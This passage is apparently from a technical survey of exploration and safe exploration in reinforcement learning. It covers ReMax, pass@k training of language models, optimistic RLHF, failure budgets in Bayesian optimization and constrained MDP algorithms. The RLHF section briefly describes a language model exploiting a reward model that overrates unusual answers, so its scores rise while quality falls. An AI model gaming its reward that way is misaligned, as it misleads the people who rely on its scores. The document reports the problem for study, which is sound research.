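Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, train a policy with ReMax, an objective that scores it by the expected value of the best of M tries, averaged over the learner's uncertainty about what each action is worth. With one try, this is the usual objective and the learner should take the action that looks best, but with more tries it can score higher by varying its actions.

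Their main example has two arms, exactly one of which pays 1. Arm 1 is the good one with probability 0.75. The learner picks arm 1 with probability p on each try, independently of its other tries. It fails completely if arm 1 is good and it never picks it, or if arm 0 is good and it never picks that, so its score is

1 − 0.75(1 − p)^M − 0.25p^M.

With one try, the score is highest at p = 1, where it is 0.75. With two tries, setting the derivative to zero gives 1.5(1 − p) = 0.5p, so p = 0.75, and the score is 1 − 0.047 − 0.141 = 0.8125. The same calculation gives these results for more tries.

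| Tries (M) | Best probability of picking arm 1 | Chance that at least one try succeeds | Chance that a given try fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 75% | 81% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 63% | 90% | 43% |
| 5 | 57% | 97% | 47% |

With more tries, the best policy succeeds more often overall, but each try is more likely to fail. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the penalty for a failed try is small. Suppose the prize is 1, each failed try subtracts c, and the learner always uses both tries. The best probability of picking arm 1 is then 0.75 + c/2. When c is 0.5, this probability reaches 1, so the learner should always pick arm 1, just as it would with a single try.

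The example also depends on the tries being independent. A learner that saw the result of its first try could pick arm 1 and switch to arm 0 if it failed. It would always succeed by the second try, with a 25% chance of failing on the first. Random variation helps a learner avoid repeating the same mistake when it cannot adapt between tries.

ReMax also responds to how much a gamble might pay. Suppose one arm always pays 2, and another pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The second arm has a lower average, but with two tries the best policy picks it 31% of the time, because if the gamble fails, the other try can still get 2 from the first arm. If the second arm paid 1 for certain, the best policy would never pick it. A more common way to encourage variety is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards a policy for being random. The usual entropy bonus would give the second arm the same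 share in both cases, because it considers only average payoffs.

In a longer task, the learner usually can't go back and try several actions from the same state. Nishimori and colleagues therefore use a network's estimates of the action values to calculate how good the best of M random choices would be. Their formula also works when M is not a whole number. They combine it with PPO, a standard method that adjusts a policy in small steps.

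On MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games, this learner beat versions of PPO with an entropy bonus or an RND bonus after ten million steps, with ten runs per game. It did best with M between 1.2 and 1.4. On Craftax, a much larger survival game, the learner used no explicit bonus and tied with PPO with an entropy bonus, earning 11.87% of the maximum reward with M = 1.2 compared with 11.85%. PPO without the bonus earned 9.31%. Raising M to 1.4 reduced the learner's score to 10.79%. On ten full Atari games, all forms of extra exploration lowered the scores, and the best values of M were about 0.9 to 1.

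These numbers are surprisingly small, given that a simulator allows millions of retries. One reason may be that the learner used its tries to choose single actions at random instead of planning routes to unexplored places. Nishimori and colleagues describe the behavior as closer to random exploration than to directed exploration. Random exploration fails on a long combination lock, so a larger M used this way probably adds noise faster than discoveries.

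### Training language models on the best of k answers

A language model that answers questions with checkable answers normally gets independent tries. The developer can sample many answers to the same question, and a wrong answer wastes only the computation that produced it. Researchers measure the result with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the same as ReMax when rewards are 0 or 1 and known for certain.

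Several groups now train directly on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. This shifts effort towards hard questions. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 16, this factor is about 13.8 when p is 1% and 0.0005 when p is 50%. Ordinary training on single answers gives both improvements equal weight.

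*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the formulas for one such method, Pass@k Training, which Chen, Qin and colleagues proposed in 2025. The model writes N answers to a question, of which W are wrong. If the method draws k of these answers at random, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − C(W, k)/C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With eight answers, one of them correct, and k = 4, this is 1 − 35/70 = 0.5. The correct answer then gets a weight of +1 in training, and each wrong answer gets only −1/7. Once five of the eight answers are correct, every possible group of four contains a correct one. All groups score the same, and the question no longer contributes to training, even though three answers in eight are still wrong. Training of this kind accepts failures as long as another try is available, so a developer who needs the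 first answer to be right would have to follow it with ordinary training.

### New solutions or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They test this by comparing pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after training. If the original model overtakes the trained one at large k, training has improved reliability but made some solutions harder to find.

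*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports such a reversal for Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper concludes that the trained model could solve essentially no problems that the original model couldn't.

A smaller model gave a different result. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO, a widely used method that compares several answers to the same question, and with GGPO, a new method. The table shows the percentage of problems solved across five benchmarks.

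| Model | 1 try | 8 tries | 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.2 | 47.4 | 62.7 |
| GRPO | 42.6 | 61.4 | 69.4 |
| GGPO | 46.6 | 66.2 | 73.9 |

Both trained models stay ahead of the original model at every number of tries tested. But GRPO's lead shrinks from 23 points with one try to under 7 with 32, so the original might overtake it with a few hundred. GGPO's lead shrinks more slowly. The experiment used one small model and one training run.

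*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives a plausible explanation for why solutions get lost, tracing the losses to problems that the original model rarely solves. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, and training samples eight answers at a time. Then 96% of these groups contain no correct answer, so they don't reinforce the rare solution. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same parameters and can erase the solution. Optimistic starting values in a network can be lost in much the same way, when updates elsewhere erase them before the learner has tried the action. Zhou's remedy is to hold the model close to its original behavior on the risky problems and train freely on the rest. In three training runs on a set of olympiad-level problems, this achieved higher single-answer accuracy and a higher success rate over many tries than GRPO.

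*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that any gain at k = 1 must come with some loss at large k. It models training as a shift of probability among a fixed set of solution strategies that many problems share. Strategies that frequently succeed gain probability, and the rest lose it, including some that are the only way to solve a few unusual problems. This model explains the reversals well, but it can't settle whether training produces new strategies, because it assumes the set is fixed.

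The distinction between new and old solutions is also unclear. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough tries it could in principle produce any solution that it has room to write down. The random guesser in the corridor also escapes eventually, so by the pass@k test, a learner that escapes every time has only become more reliable at something the guesser could already do. For practical purposes, though, raising the chance of success from one in a million to near certainty is a new ability. The experiments with 32 or 64 tries therefore show only that ordinary training can lose solutions the model could previously find in a few dozen tries, and that how much it loses depends on the method.

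### Optimism when people judge the answers

Programs can't check the answers to many language model tasks. For these tasks, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward model to these judgments, and train the language model to score well on it without moving too far from its original behavior. A bad answer does no lasting harm here either, but each comparison takes someone's time, so the number of tries matters more than with automatic checking.

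*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies optimism to this setting. In each round, the language model answers the same question twice, once with its current policy and once with the previous one, and a person picks the better answer. The algorithm refits the reward model to all comparisons so far, adds a bonus for answers that the remaining plausible reward models score differently, and computes the next policy from the total. The language model therefore tends to give answers that might be very good, and the next comparison tests whether they are.

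They prove that the regret of this method grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas the bounds for optimistic learners in MDPs grow with the square root. The difference comes from the penalty for moving away from the original behavior. Without the penalty, a small error in the estimated rewards can switch the policy from the best action to another one, and the loss is about as large as the error. The penalty makes the policy change gradually as the estimates change, so the loss near the best policy is proportional to the square of the error. If errors shrink like 1/√n, their squares shrink like 1/n, and over ten thousand rounds the errors add up to about twenty times as much as their squares. Regret is measured here against the policy that does best after the penalty is subtracted, which is an easier standard to meet.

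The proof assumes that the true reward function is among a finite set of candidates. Calculating the bonus requires solving a difficult optimization problem in every round, and Wu and colleagues propose a second method that avoids this calculation. The guarantees for both methods are theoretical.

Optimism in this setting also depends on people continuing to judge the answers. Wu and colleagues describe a well-known problem with training on a fixed set of comparisons. The language model drifts towards unusual answers that the reward model overrates, so its scores rise while its answers get worse. An optimistic learner seeks out such answers on purpose, and the overestimates can be detected and corrected only if people then compare those answers with others.

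## How should a fixed allowance of failures be spent?

*Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr et al., 2020) addresses tasks in which failures are tolerable but limited, and gives two examples. A child learning to ride a bicycle falls a few times, and the bruises heal. An engineer who tunes a drilling machine to work faster may break some bits, which cost money but can be replaced. The engineer might have time for 20 trials and five spare bits, and has to decide which trials are worth risking a bit on.

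### Choosing the next trial from a model

Engineers usually do such tuning with *Bayesian optimization*. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, uses the results so far to predict the result of every untried setting, with a margin of error that is narrow near tried settings and wide far from them. A scoring rule then uses the predictions to pick the next trial. One common rule adds a multiple of the margin to the predicted result, which extends the UCB rule for gambling machines to settings that vary continuously. A second model can predict a quantity that has to stay within a limit, such as a motor's temperature, and so estimate each setting's probability of failure.

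Bayesian optimization suits machines because it needs few trials. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that most studies on real hardware tune fewer than ten settings.

### No failures, or no limit on them

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, aims for no failures. The engineer supplies at least one safe setting to start from. The algorithm tries another setting only if even the worst result in that setting's predicted range is within the safety limit. It uses some trials to look for a better result and others to test settings near the edge of the safe region so that the region can grow.

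SafeOpt cannot cross a dangerous gap, because its safe region grows outward from the starting point. Suppose a drill is safe at low speed with high pressure and at high speed with low pressure, but breaks bits everywhere in between. An engineer who uses SafeOpt and starts at low speed will never find the high-speed settings, even if they are much better.

Constrained methods require only that the final setting be safe, however many failures occur during the search. A popular one, expected improvement with constraints (EIC), multiplies the expected improvement from a setting by the probability that the setting is safe, both estimated by the model. This steers the search away from settings known to be unsafe but does not limit how often it fails in new regions.

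*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco et al., 2021) compared these approaches on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole on a rotating arm that a motor has to keep upright. Its algorithm, also called GoSafe, extends SafeOpt so that it can cross gaps. It begins with ordinary SafeOpt trials, then starts the pendulum from different positions to learn where the known safe controllers can still rescue it. Finally, it tries controllers that may be unsafe, and switches to a safe backup if the pendulum nears the edge of the region where a rescue is possible.

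After 20 SafeOpt trials and 100 trials of mapping that region, GoSafe searched more widely and found a second group of safe controllers, one of which was slightly better than SafeOpt's best. The pole never dropped. EIC found a similarly good controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but failed 10 and 7 times respectively. Part of its speed came from a different model setting that Baumann and colleagues chose to make EIC explore faster. Even so, a designer who can accept ten failures could probably have saved a hundred trials here. GoSafe also needs time to intervene, so it can catch a tilting pole but may not be able to stop a drill bit from snapping without warning.

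### The rising price of a failure

How much a failure matters depends on how many more are allowed. Suppose the engineer has ten trials left and can choose between two kinds of change. A cautious change makes the drill 1 point faster and breaks a bit one time in twenty, while a bold change makes it 3 points faster and breaks a bit half the time. Gains add up, a failed trial gains nothing, and tuning stops once the allowed failures are used up.

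The bold change gains 1.5 points on average and the cautious one 0.95, a difference of 0.55. But the bold change is also 45 percentage points more likely to use up a failure. Working backwards from the last trial gives the price of that failure:

- With five failures left, losing one reduces the expected gain from the other nine trials from 12.8 points to 11.9, a loss of 0.84 before rounding. The extra risk costs 0.45 × 0.84 = 0.38 points, so the bold change is worth it.
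- With one failure left, losing it forfeits the whole 7.4 points expected from the other nine trials. The extra risk costs 0.45 × 7.4 = 3.3 points, so the engineer should be cautious.

In the second case, the engineer should be cautious until the last trial and then take more risk, because any failures left in the allowance afterwards have no use.

### A rule for spending the allowance

A real engineer doesn't know these gains and probabilities, and the estimates change with every trial. Marco and colleagues therefore use a simpler rule in their algorithm, failures-aware excursion search (XsF). The designer sets a number of trials T and a number of failures B. The algorithm keeps a required probability of safety, ρ, which starts at 10% in their experiments, and repeats these steps:

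1. It updates its models with the latest result and counts the remaining trials and failures.
2. It raises or lowers ρ according to both counts and whether the latest trial failed.
3. If ρ is above 50%, it considers only settings whose estimated probability of safety is at least ρ, and tries the most promising one.
4. If ρ is 50% or less, it drops this requirement. It multiplies each setting's promise by its probability of safety and tries the setting with the highest product, which may lie far outside the known safe region.

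A setting is promising if, according to the model, it has a good chance of reaching the estimated best possible result. Until the algorithm has found a safe setting, it always chooses as in step 4, so it doesn't need a safe starting point. Once the allowance is used up, the algorithm sets ρ to 99% for the remaining trials.

The adjustment in step 2 uses z, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability ρ. A ρ of 50% corresponds to z = 0, 99% to 2.33 and 1% to −2.33. With b failures and t trials left, the change in z is

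F · (2.33 − z)/b + (−2.33 − z) · b/(2t),

where F is 1 if the latest trial failed and 0 otherwise. The first term demands more safety after a failure, and its effect is strongest when few failures remain. The second term gradually relaxes the demand, and does so faster when there are many failures left per remaining trial.

Suppose ten trials remain and ρ has been 75%. The rule gives these new values.

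| Latest trial | 5 failures left | 1 failure left |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 47% | 70% |
| Failed | 60% | 98.5% |

After a success, the learner with five failures left lowers the probability of safety it requires to below 50% and may leave the safe region, while the learner with one left has to stay. Suppose a nearby setting has a promise of 1 and is 95% likely to be safe, and a distant one has a promise of 5 and is 40% likely to be safe. The learner with one failure left must choose the nearby setting. The learner with five left chooses the distant one because 0.40 × 5 is greater than 0.95 × 1, and accepts a 60% risk of failure. After a failure, the learner with one left becomes extremely cautious. The learner with five left still lowers its requirement from 75% to 60%, because half of its remaining trials can fail.

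The rule is a sensible heuristic, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner stays within its allowance. Over twenty more trials, each exactly 99% safe, the chance of at least one extra failure would still be 18%, and it would be higher if the model is overconfident.

### How well the rule works

Marco and colleagues tested XsF on two standard mathematical functions, one with six settings and one with ten. They added artificial unsafe areas and allowed 100 trials and 10 failures. The table shows averages over 50 runs. The gap is the difference between the best safe result found and the best possible one. PESC is another constrained method that ignores the allowance. Both PESC and EIC had to stop once they had used up the allowance.

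| Method | Gap, 6 settings | Safe trials, 6 settings | Gap, 10 settings | Safe trials, 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XsF | 0.09 | 90% | 0.70 | 28% |
| PESC | 0.14 | 61% | 0.74 | 16% |
| EIC | 0.33 | 68% | 0.75 | 15% |

XsF did best on both functions, though its lead over PESC on the first is small compared with the variation between runs. No method came close to the best possible result on the second. A run of 100 trials that stayed within the allowance would have at least 90% safe trials, so XsF must usually have stopped early or exceeded the allowance on the second function.

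It is also unclear how much of XsF's advantage comes from rationing failures, because it measures promise differently from the other methods. In a separate test without constraints, this measure alone reached a gap of 0.02 on the six-setting function, compared with 0.34 for the next best method. A fairer test would have used the same measure for every method.

One practical task was to shrink a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. A trial failed if the network took up more than 15 kilobytes. Each trial took about 25 minutes, and the researchers allowed 20 trials and 5 failures. Over five repetitions, XsF had the best and most consistent results. Its best network took up 12.4 kilobytes and misread 0.76% of the test digits. With 100 trials and 15 failures allowed, XsF also found the best controller for a simulated cart that balances a pole.

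### Limiting the size of failures

A count of failures treats a motor that runs one degree too hot the same as one that burns out. *VABO* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the total size of the violations. The designer chooses how to weight each one, for example by the square of the excess, so that one violation of 3 degrees counts as much as nine violations of 1 degree. Before each trial, the algorithm rules out any setting that is too likely to use more than a chosen share of the remaining allowance. If the model is right, the total stays within the allowance with a probability the designer sets beforehand.

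They tested this on a detailed simulation of a cooling system, adjusting a valve and two fans to save power while limiting the temperature at the compressor. With a budget of 10, power use fell by about 9% in 20 steps. A constrained method without a budget saved power slightly more slowly and exceeded that budget more than tenfold. Even with a budget of zero, VABO improved faster than a SafeOpt-type method, perhaps because VABO enlarged the safe region only when that helped save power. *Controller Performance Optimization with Unmodeled Constraints* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to conditions that change over time, such as the weather.

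VABO can also count failures if the designer scores any violation as 1, but it then rations them poorly. If a trial may use the whole remaining budget, the algorithm takes no extra precautions until the budget is gone. If a trial may use only a tenth of a budget of five, a single failure exceeds that limit, so the algorithm avoids risk from the start. The rule in XsF changes more gradually.

### Learning more from each crash

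A learner can make more progress within a fixed allowance of failures if it learns more from each one. A crashed trial often produces no usable measurement, because the robot fell or someone pressed the emergency stop. Engineers commonly assign the trial a fixed penalty or use the data from before the crash, such as the distance a robot walked. Stenger and Abel (2022), in *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems*, warn that both can require considerable knowledge of the task, since a badly chosen value distorts the model near the edge of the safe region.

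*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that doesn't need an invented value for a crash. When a trial succeeds, the model receives the actual measurement, such as the current drawn by the motors. When a trial crashes, the model uses only the fact that the measurement would have been above some threshold, which it estimates from the data. A real four-legged robot jumped significantly higher with this method than with manual tuning.

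### Failure counts on real robots

Few researchers have tested fixed allowances on real robots. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware studies published up to 2025. Sixteen used safe exploration, five modeled crashes, and 57 used the basic method with no extensions. For failure budgets in robotics, they cite *Learning to Climb* (Yu, Cao and Rosendo, 2022). The legged robot in that study completed more trials than it did with rival methods and found settings at least as good.

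The survey also gives reasons to doubt that methods meant to avoid all failures do so in practice. Most applications of SafeOpt set the width of the safety margin by a rule of thumb, which often invalidates the safety guarantee. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) shows standard safe methods breaking the safety limit when measurements occasionally contain very large errors. But these methods can work when used carefully. In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) tuned several gaits on a real robot without any unsafe interactions.

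*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) gives the most detailed recent counts. In its method, CrashPBO, a person watches the robot, says which of two trials was better, and reports crashes. The algorithm ranks every crash below every success. On test functions, this reduced crashes by 63% when each new trial was compared with the best so far, but by only a third when each comparison used two new trials.

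On a real Furuta pendulum, 4 of 20 attempts to swing the pole upright failed with CrashPBO, compared with 8 without crash reports and 9 with random settings. With a small weight attached, the counts were 6, 8 and 12. Each count comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of the difference. On a small self-balancing robot, users reported 4 crashes in 20 trials of one task and 3 in 20 of another, but the 3 in the second task were complaints that the robot turned too slowly. Studies may count different things as failures, so comparing their totals requires checking what each one counted.

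Three people also used CrashPBO to tune a quadcopter's backflips, and each had two or three crashes in 15 trials. A trial typically took 75 seconds if the quadcopter crashed and 25 if it didn't. If a crash does no harm beyond the lost time, the designer doesn't need a separate allowance for failures and can count each crash as three trials.

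## Can a learner be optimistic about reward and cautious about danger?

A fixed allowance of failures suits an engineer who runs a few dozen trials. A learner that runs for thousands of episodes more often has to limit its failure rate. This task can be modeled as a constrained MDP, in which the learner maximizes reward while keeping the expected cost per episode within a limit. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, a limit of 0.10 means a policy may crash in at most one episode in ten on average.

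The best policy under such a limit may need to make random choices. Suppose a careful policy earns 1 point and crashes in 5% of episodes, while a fast one earns 3 points and crashes in 20%. Only the careful policy meets a 10% limit. But a learner that picks the fast policy at random one time in three crashes in 10% of episodes, which also meets the limit, and earns 1.67 points on average. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, point out that an ordinary MDP always has a best policy with no randomness. They add that the usual method of working backwards from the last step fails under such a limit, so they use linear programming.

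### Two readings of an uncertain cost

A learner that doesn't yet know the environment can only estimate each policy's cost. Suppose the cost limit is 0.10 and a promising policy has an estimated cost of 0.06, with a margin of error of 0.05. An optimistic learner assumes the cost is 0.01 and uses the policy, while a cautious learner assumes it is 0.11 and holds off. Four times as much data halves the margin, so if the estimate stays at 0.06, the cautious figure falls to 0.085 and the cautious learner can use the policy too.

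But the cautious learner has to get those data without running the policy. Some come from other policies, because two policies that differ on the straights may take the same bends. The learner can also mix the new policy with a known safe one. If the safe policy has a cost of 0.04, the learner can choose at random before each episode, picking the new policy with probability 6/7. Even if the new policy's cost is as high as the cautious estimate of 0.11, the average is then 6/7 × 0.11 + 1/7 × 0.04 = 0.10. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to set the probabilities for a learner with several objectives.

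How often the learner can use the new policy depends on the *slack*, the margin by which the safe policy's cost stays below the limit. Here the slack is 0.06. If the safe policy's cost were 0.09, the slack would be 0.01 and the learner could use the new policy only half the time.

### Optimism about both

Efroni and colleagues' 2020 algorithms are optimistic about cost as well as reward. According to Bura and colleagues, one of them, OptCMDP, searches every MDP that fits the data for the MDP and policy that together give the highest reward while keeping cost within the limit. The policy with a cost somewhere between 0.01 and 0.11 qualifies because it is safe in at least one of these MDPs. A variant adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions instead of searching through MDPs.

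For S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the regret and the total violation are both of order S√(AH⁴K), ignoring logarithmic factors. The total violation adds up the amount by which each episode exceeds the limit, so episodes under the limit don't offset those over it. The argument resembles the regret proof for UCBVI: the optimistic estimate of the cost is within the limit, so the true cost can exceed the limit only by about the sum of the error margins along the learner's path.

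When the number of episodes grows a hundredfold, the average excess per episode therefore falls by a factor of ten. This is a reasonable tradeoff if failures do little harm, since the learner needs no safe policy to start from. But the bound is weak early on. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, and ignoring constants, it allows an average excess of 2 per episode over the first million episodes, which is useless if the limit is 0.10.

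### A bonus on reward and a margin on cost

Bura and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), aims to stay within the limit in every episode. The designer supplies a safe baseline policy and its expected cost. The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. For a set number of episodes, it follows the baseline and records what happens.
2. Before each later episode, it estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs, with a margin of error for each.
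3. It raises the estimated cost of each action by a margin that covers the errors in both the cost and the transition probabilities.
4. It adds a bonus to the reward of each action, which is also larger for actions it has rarely tried.
5. It finds the plausible model and policy that together promise the most reward while the raised cost stays within the limit, and follows that policy for one episode.

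The learner treats a rarely tried action as both more rewarding and more dangerous than it would from the data alone. The optimism in step 5 lets it choose a model in which dangerous states are hard to reach. The policy is still safe in the true environment, because the margin in step 3 is at least as large as any difference the choice of model can make to the cost. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, where the designer chooses δ, this holds in every episode.

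The bonus has to be large because caution can exclude the best policy. Suppose the best policy's cost is exactly at the limit of 0.10 and its margin is 0.02. Its raised cost is 0.12, so the learner can use it only in a mixture with the baseline. If the learner knows the baseline well, it must use the baseline in a quarter of episodes when the baseline's cost is 0.04, and in half when it is 0.08. The bonus has to make up for the lost reward, which grows as the slack shrinks. DOPE's bonus is therefore roughly the margin on cost, multiplied by H and divided by the slack.

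The slack also appears in the guarantee. Apart from constants and logarithms, DOPE's regret is at most

SH³√(AK) / slack,

and the learner follows the baseline alone for about S²AH⁴/slack² episodes. The table applies these formulas to ten states, four actions, ten steps and a limit of 1 failure per episode.

| Baseline's failures per episode | Slack | Episodes with the baseline alone | Regret bound |
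|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.25 million | 25,000√K |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 25 million | 50,000√K |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 400 million | 200,000√K |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 40 billion | 2,000,000√K |

Halving the slack doubles the regret bound and quadruples the time spent using the baseline. These are worst-case figures, and Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on much easier problems. In one simulation, a device plays media from a buffer that holds up to 20 packets. At each of ten steps, the learner chooses between a fast and a slow connection. It tries to keep the buffer from running empty. It may use the fast connection at most five times per episode on average, and the baseline used it once.

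Over 20 runs, DOPE never exceeded the limit. OptCMDP learned fastest but exceeded it by a lot. OptPess-LP, an earlier cautious algorithm by Liu and colleagues, also stayed within the limit, but it kept returning to the baseline for so long that its regret was still growing in proportion to time. Bura and colleagues attribute this to OptPess-LP being optimistic only about reward, and say this optimism was too weak to offset its caution about cost.

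In tests with baselines that used up more of the limit, regret was slightly lower, although the bound predicts the opposite because a riskier baseline leaves less slack. The likely reason is that a riskier baseline also earns more while the learner depends on it. A designer who can choose between several safe baselines shouldn't pick the most cautious one just because it gives a better bound.

### Limits on every step

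Mixing policies works because the limit applies to an average. It doesn't work for a robot that must never drive into a pool of water, because even a one-in-a-hundred chance of driving in breaks the limit. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) study limits that apply at every step in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*. Each state has a fixed cost and is unsafe if that cost exceeds a threshold. Every entry into an unsafe state adds the full excess to the total violation, and the learner gets a noisy reading of a state's cost only when it enters that state.

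Their algorithm, SUCBVI, starts without a safe policy and assumes only that one exists. It treats each state as safe until readings show otherwise and assumes that an action can lead only to states where it has led before. Before each episode, it works backwards to find the states in which every action might lead to an unsafe state. Castellano and colleagues' barrier function propagates information about danger in a similar way. SUCBVI then plans optimistically for reward among the actions that still look safe.

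Over T steps, its total violation is at most about

√(ST) + S²AH².

The first term comes from states only slightly over the threshold, which take many noisy readings to identify. The second comes from surprises, when an action leads to a next state it hasn't led to before from the same state and step. There are S²AH combinations of state, action, step and next state. Each can surprise the learner only once, and a surprise can spoil at most the H steps of one episode. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, the second term is 40,000, and the first takes 160 million steps to reach that level.

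If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some gap, the first term becomes S divided by the gap and, apart from logarithms, no longer grows with time. For a gap of 0.5, the term is 20.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most HK/24 (about 4% of the largest possible reward) in every environment, its expected violation is at least of order √(ST) in some environment. A learner without prior knowledge can therefore avoid violations only by giving up a substantial part of the reward in some environment. They also construct environments in which a learner without a safety limit can have regret that grows more slowly than √T. With the limit, any learner whose violation grows more slowly than T by a fixed power of T has regret of at least order √(HST) in one of these environments.

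### When a limit makes learning easier

These bounds cover the hardest environments, but some environments are much easier. In October 2026, Zuo and colleagues gave bounds that adapt to the environment when both states and actions are subject to limits at every step. Their algorithm, SVAE, does not need a known safe policy.

A safety limit can help the learner. Suppose the only random element in a task is a slippery shortcut, and the limit rules it out. Every safe policy then has a predictable result, so the learner can compare them after very few tries. SVAE uses this by reducing its exploration bonuses where observed results vary little. If the total reward of every safe policy has no randomness, SVAE's regret grows only with powers of the logarithm of K instead of with √K.

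The learner must still discover that the shortcut is unsafe. Zuo and colleagues measure how hard this is by adding up a number for each unsafe action that a safe policy could come across. An action that exceeds the limit by a gap g adds 1/g², so a gap of 0.1 adds 100. An action that stays within the limit but sometimes leads to a state with no safe action adds that state's difficulty divided by the chance of reaching it. If the chance is one in a hundred and the state has a single action with a gap of 0.1, the action leading there adds 10,000.

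Rare dangers behind harmless-looking actions are therefore the hardest to learn about. SVAE does not reduce its margins on cost when costs vary little, because an action can produce the same low cost many times in a row before a rare large one.

A lower bound confirms that both kinds of difficulty are real. Even if chance plays no part in any safe policy, the learner must incur some regret to identify the unsafe actions. The best known upper and lower bounds on this part of the regret still differ by a factor of H√S.

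### Exploring safely without a reward

Designers sometimes want a learner to explore before they have settled on a reward, so that it can later plan for any reward they choose. The learner must then explore widely, which seems hard to do safely. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) proves that it is possible under certain conditions. The paper's method, SWEET, repeatedly picks the policy its model is least certain about, among those whose cautious cost estimate is within the limit.

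The proof again depends on mixing policies. Suppose an unsafe policy is acceptable if the learner uses it in one episode out of ten and the baseline in the rest. The mixture reaches every state the unsafe policy reaches, only a tenth as often. If the model predicts the mixture accurately, its predictions for the unsafe policy cannot be far off either. The learner can therefore learn about policies it could never safely follow in every episode.

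The designer must supply a baseline with known slack κ and tell the learner the cost of every action, though not where actions lead. There must also be a margin Δ between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. With rewards and costs scaled to add up to at most 1 per episode, an unconstrained learner needs about HS²A/ε² episodes to plan within ε of the best policy for any reward. SWEET needs about

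(HS²A/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²).

The slack matters little if the designer wants high accuracy. With ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.06, it adds less than 3%. But the phrase "nearly no additional" in the title applies only if Δ is treated as a constant. If the limit is 0.10 and the safest policy has no cost, Δ is 0.10 and the bound is a hundred times larger than without the limit. The bound grows by another factor of this kind if the final policy must obey a different limit from the one during exploration. The number of episodes may therefore be much larger, even though it grows with the size of the environment and the accuracy in almost the same way.

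Xiong and colleagues have a version for step-wise limits that needs no baseline. Safety increases the number of episodes needed by a term that grows with 1/ε, while the main term grows with 1/ε². In the example with ten states, four actions and ten steps, the extra term is about 1% of the main one for ε = 0.1. The learner still enters unsafe states as it explores.

### Robots and other continuous systems

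A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so the learner cannot keep a separate count for each state. Three recent algorithms from overlapping groups at ETH Zurich instead use a statistical model of the robot's dynamics. The model predicts the next state with a margin of error, much as the models in Bayesian optimization do for untried settings. The proofs assume that the dynamics are smooth, with a known bound on how complicated they can be, and that random disturbances follow a bell curve.

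*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) starts from a set of policies known to be safe. At first it ignores the task's reward. Among the policies whose worst-case cost is within the limit, it chooses the one that visits the most uncertain states. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies fall within that limit. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to earning reward.

The separate phase addresses a weakness of ordinary optimism. Suppose a car can take a bend safely at low speed, the best policy takes it at high speed, and medium speed earns no extra reward. A learner that pursues only reward has no reason to try medium speed, even though data from that speed would show that high speed is safe too.

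With high probability, ActSafe stays within the limit in every episode and ends with a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by safe steps. But the number of episodes in the guarantee grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64. The guarantee also doesn't cover reward during the first phase.

In ten episodes on each of two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost. A version that used the model's best estimate without the margin of error did incur costs. However, ActSafe earned less reward than the unsafe methods. For harder navigation tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the statistical model with a group of neural networks. The learner collected data without enforcing safety for the first 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total. After that, it exceeded the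 safety limit far less than rival methods.

### Handing over to a safe policy

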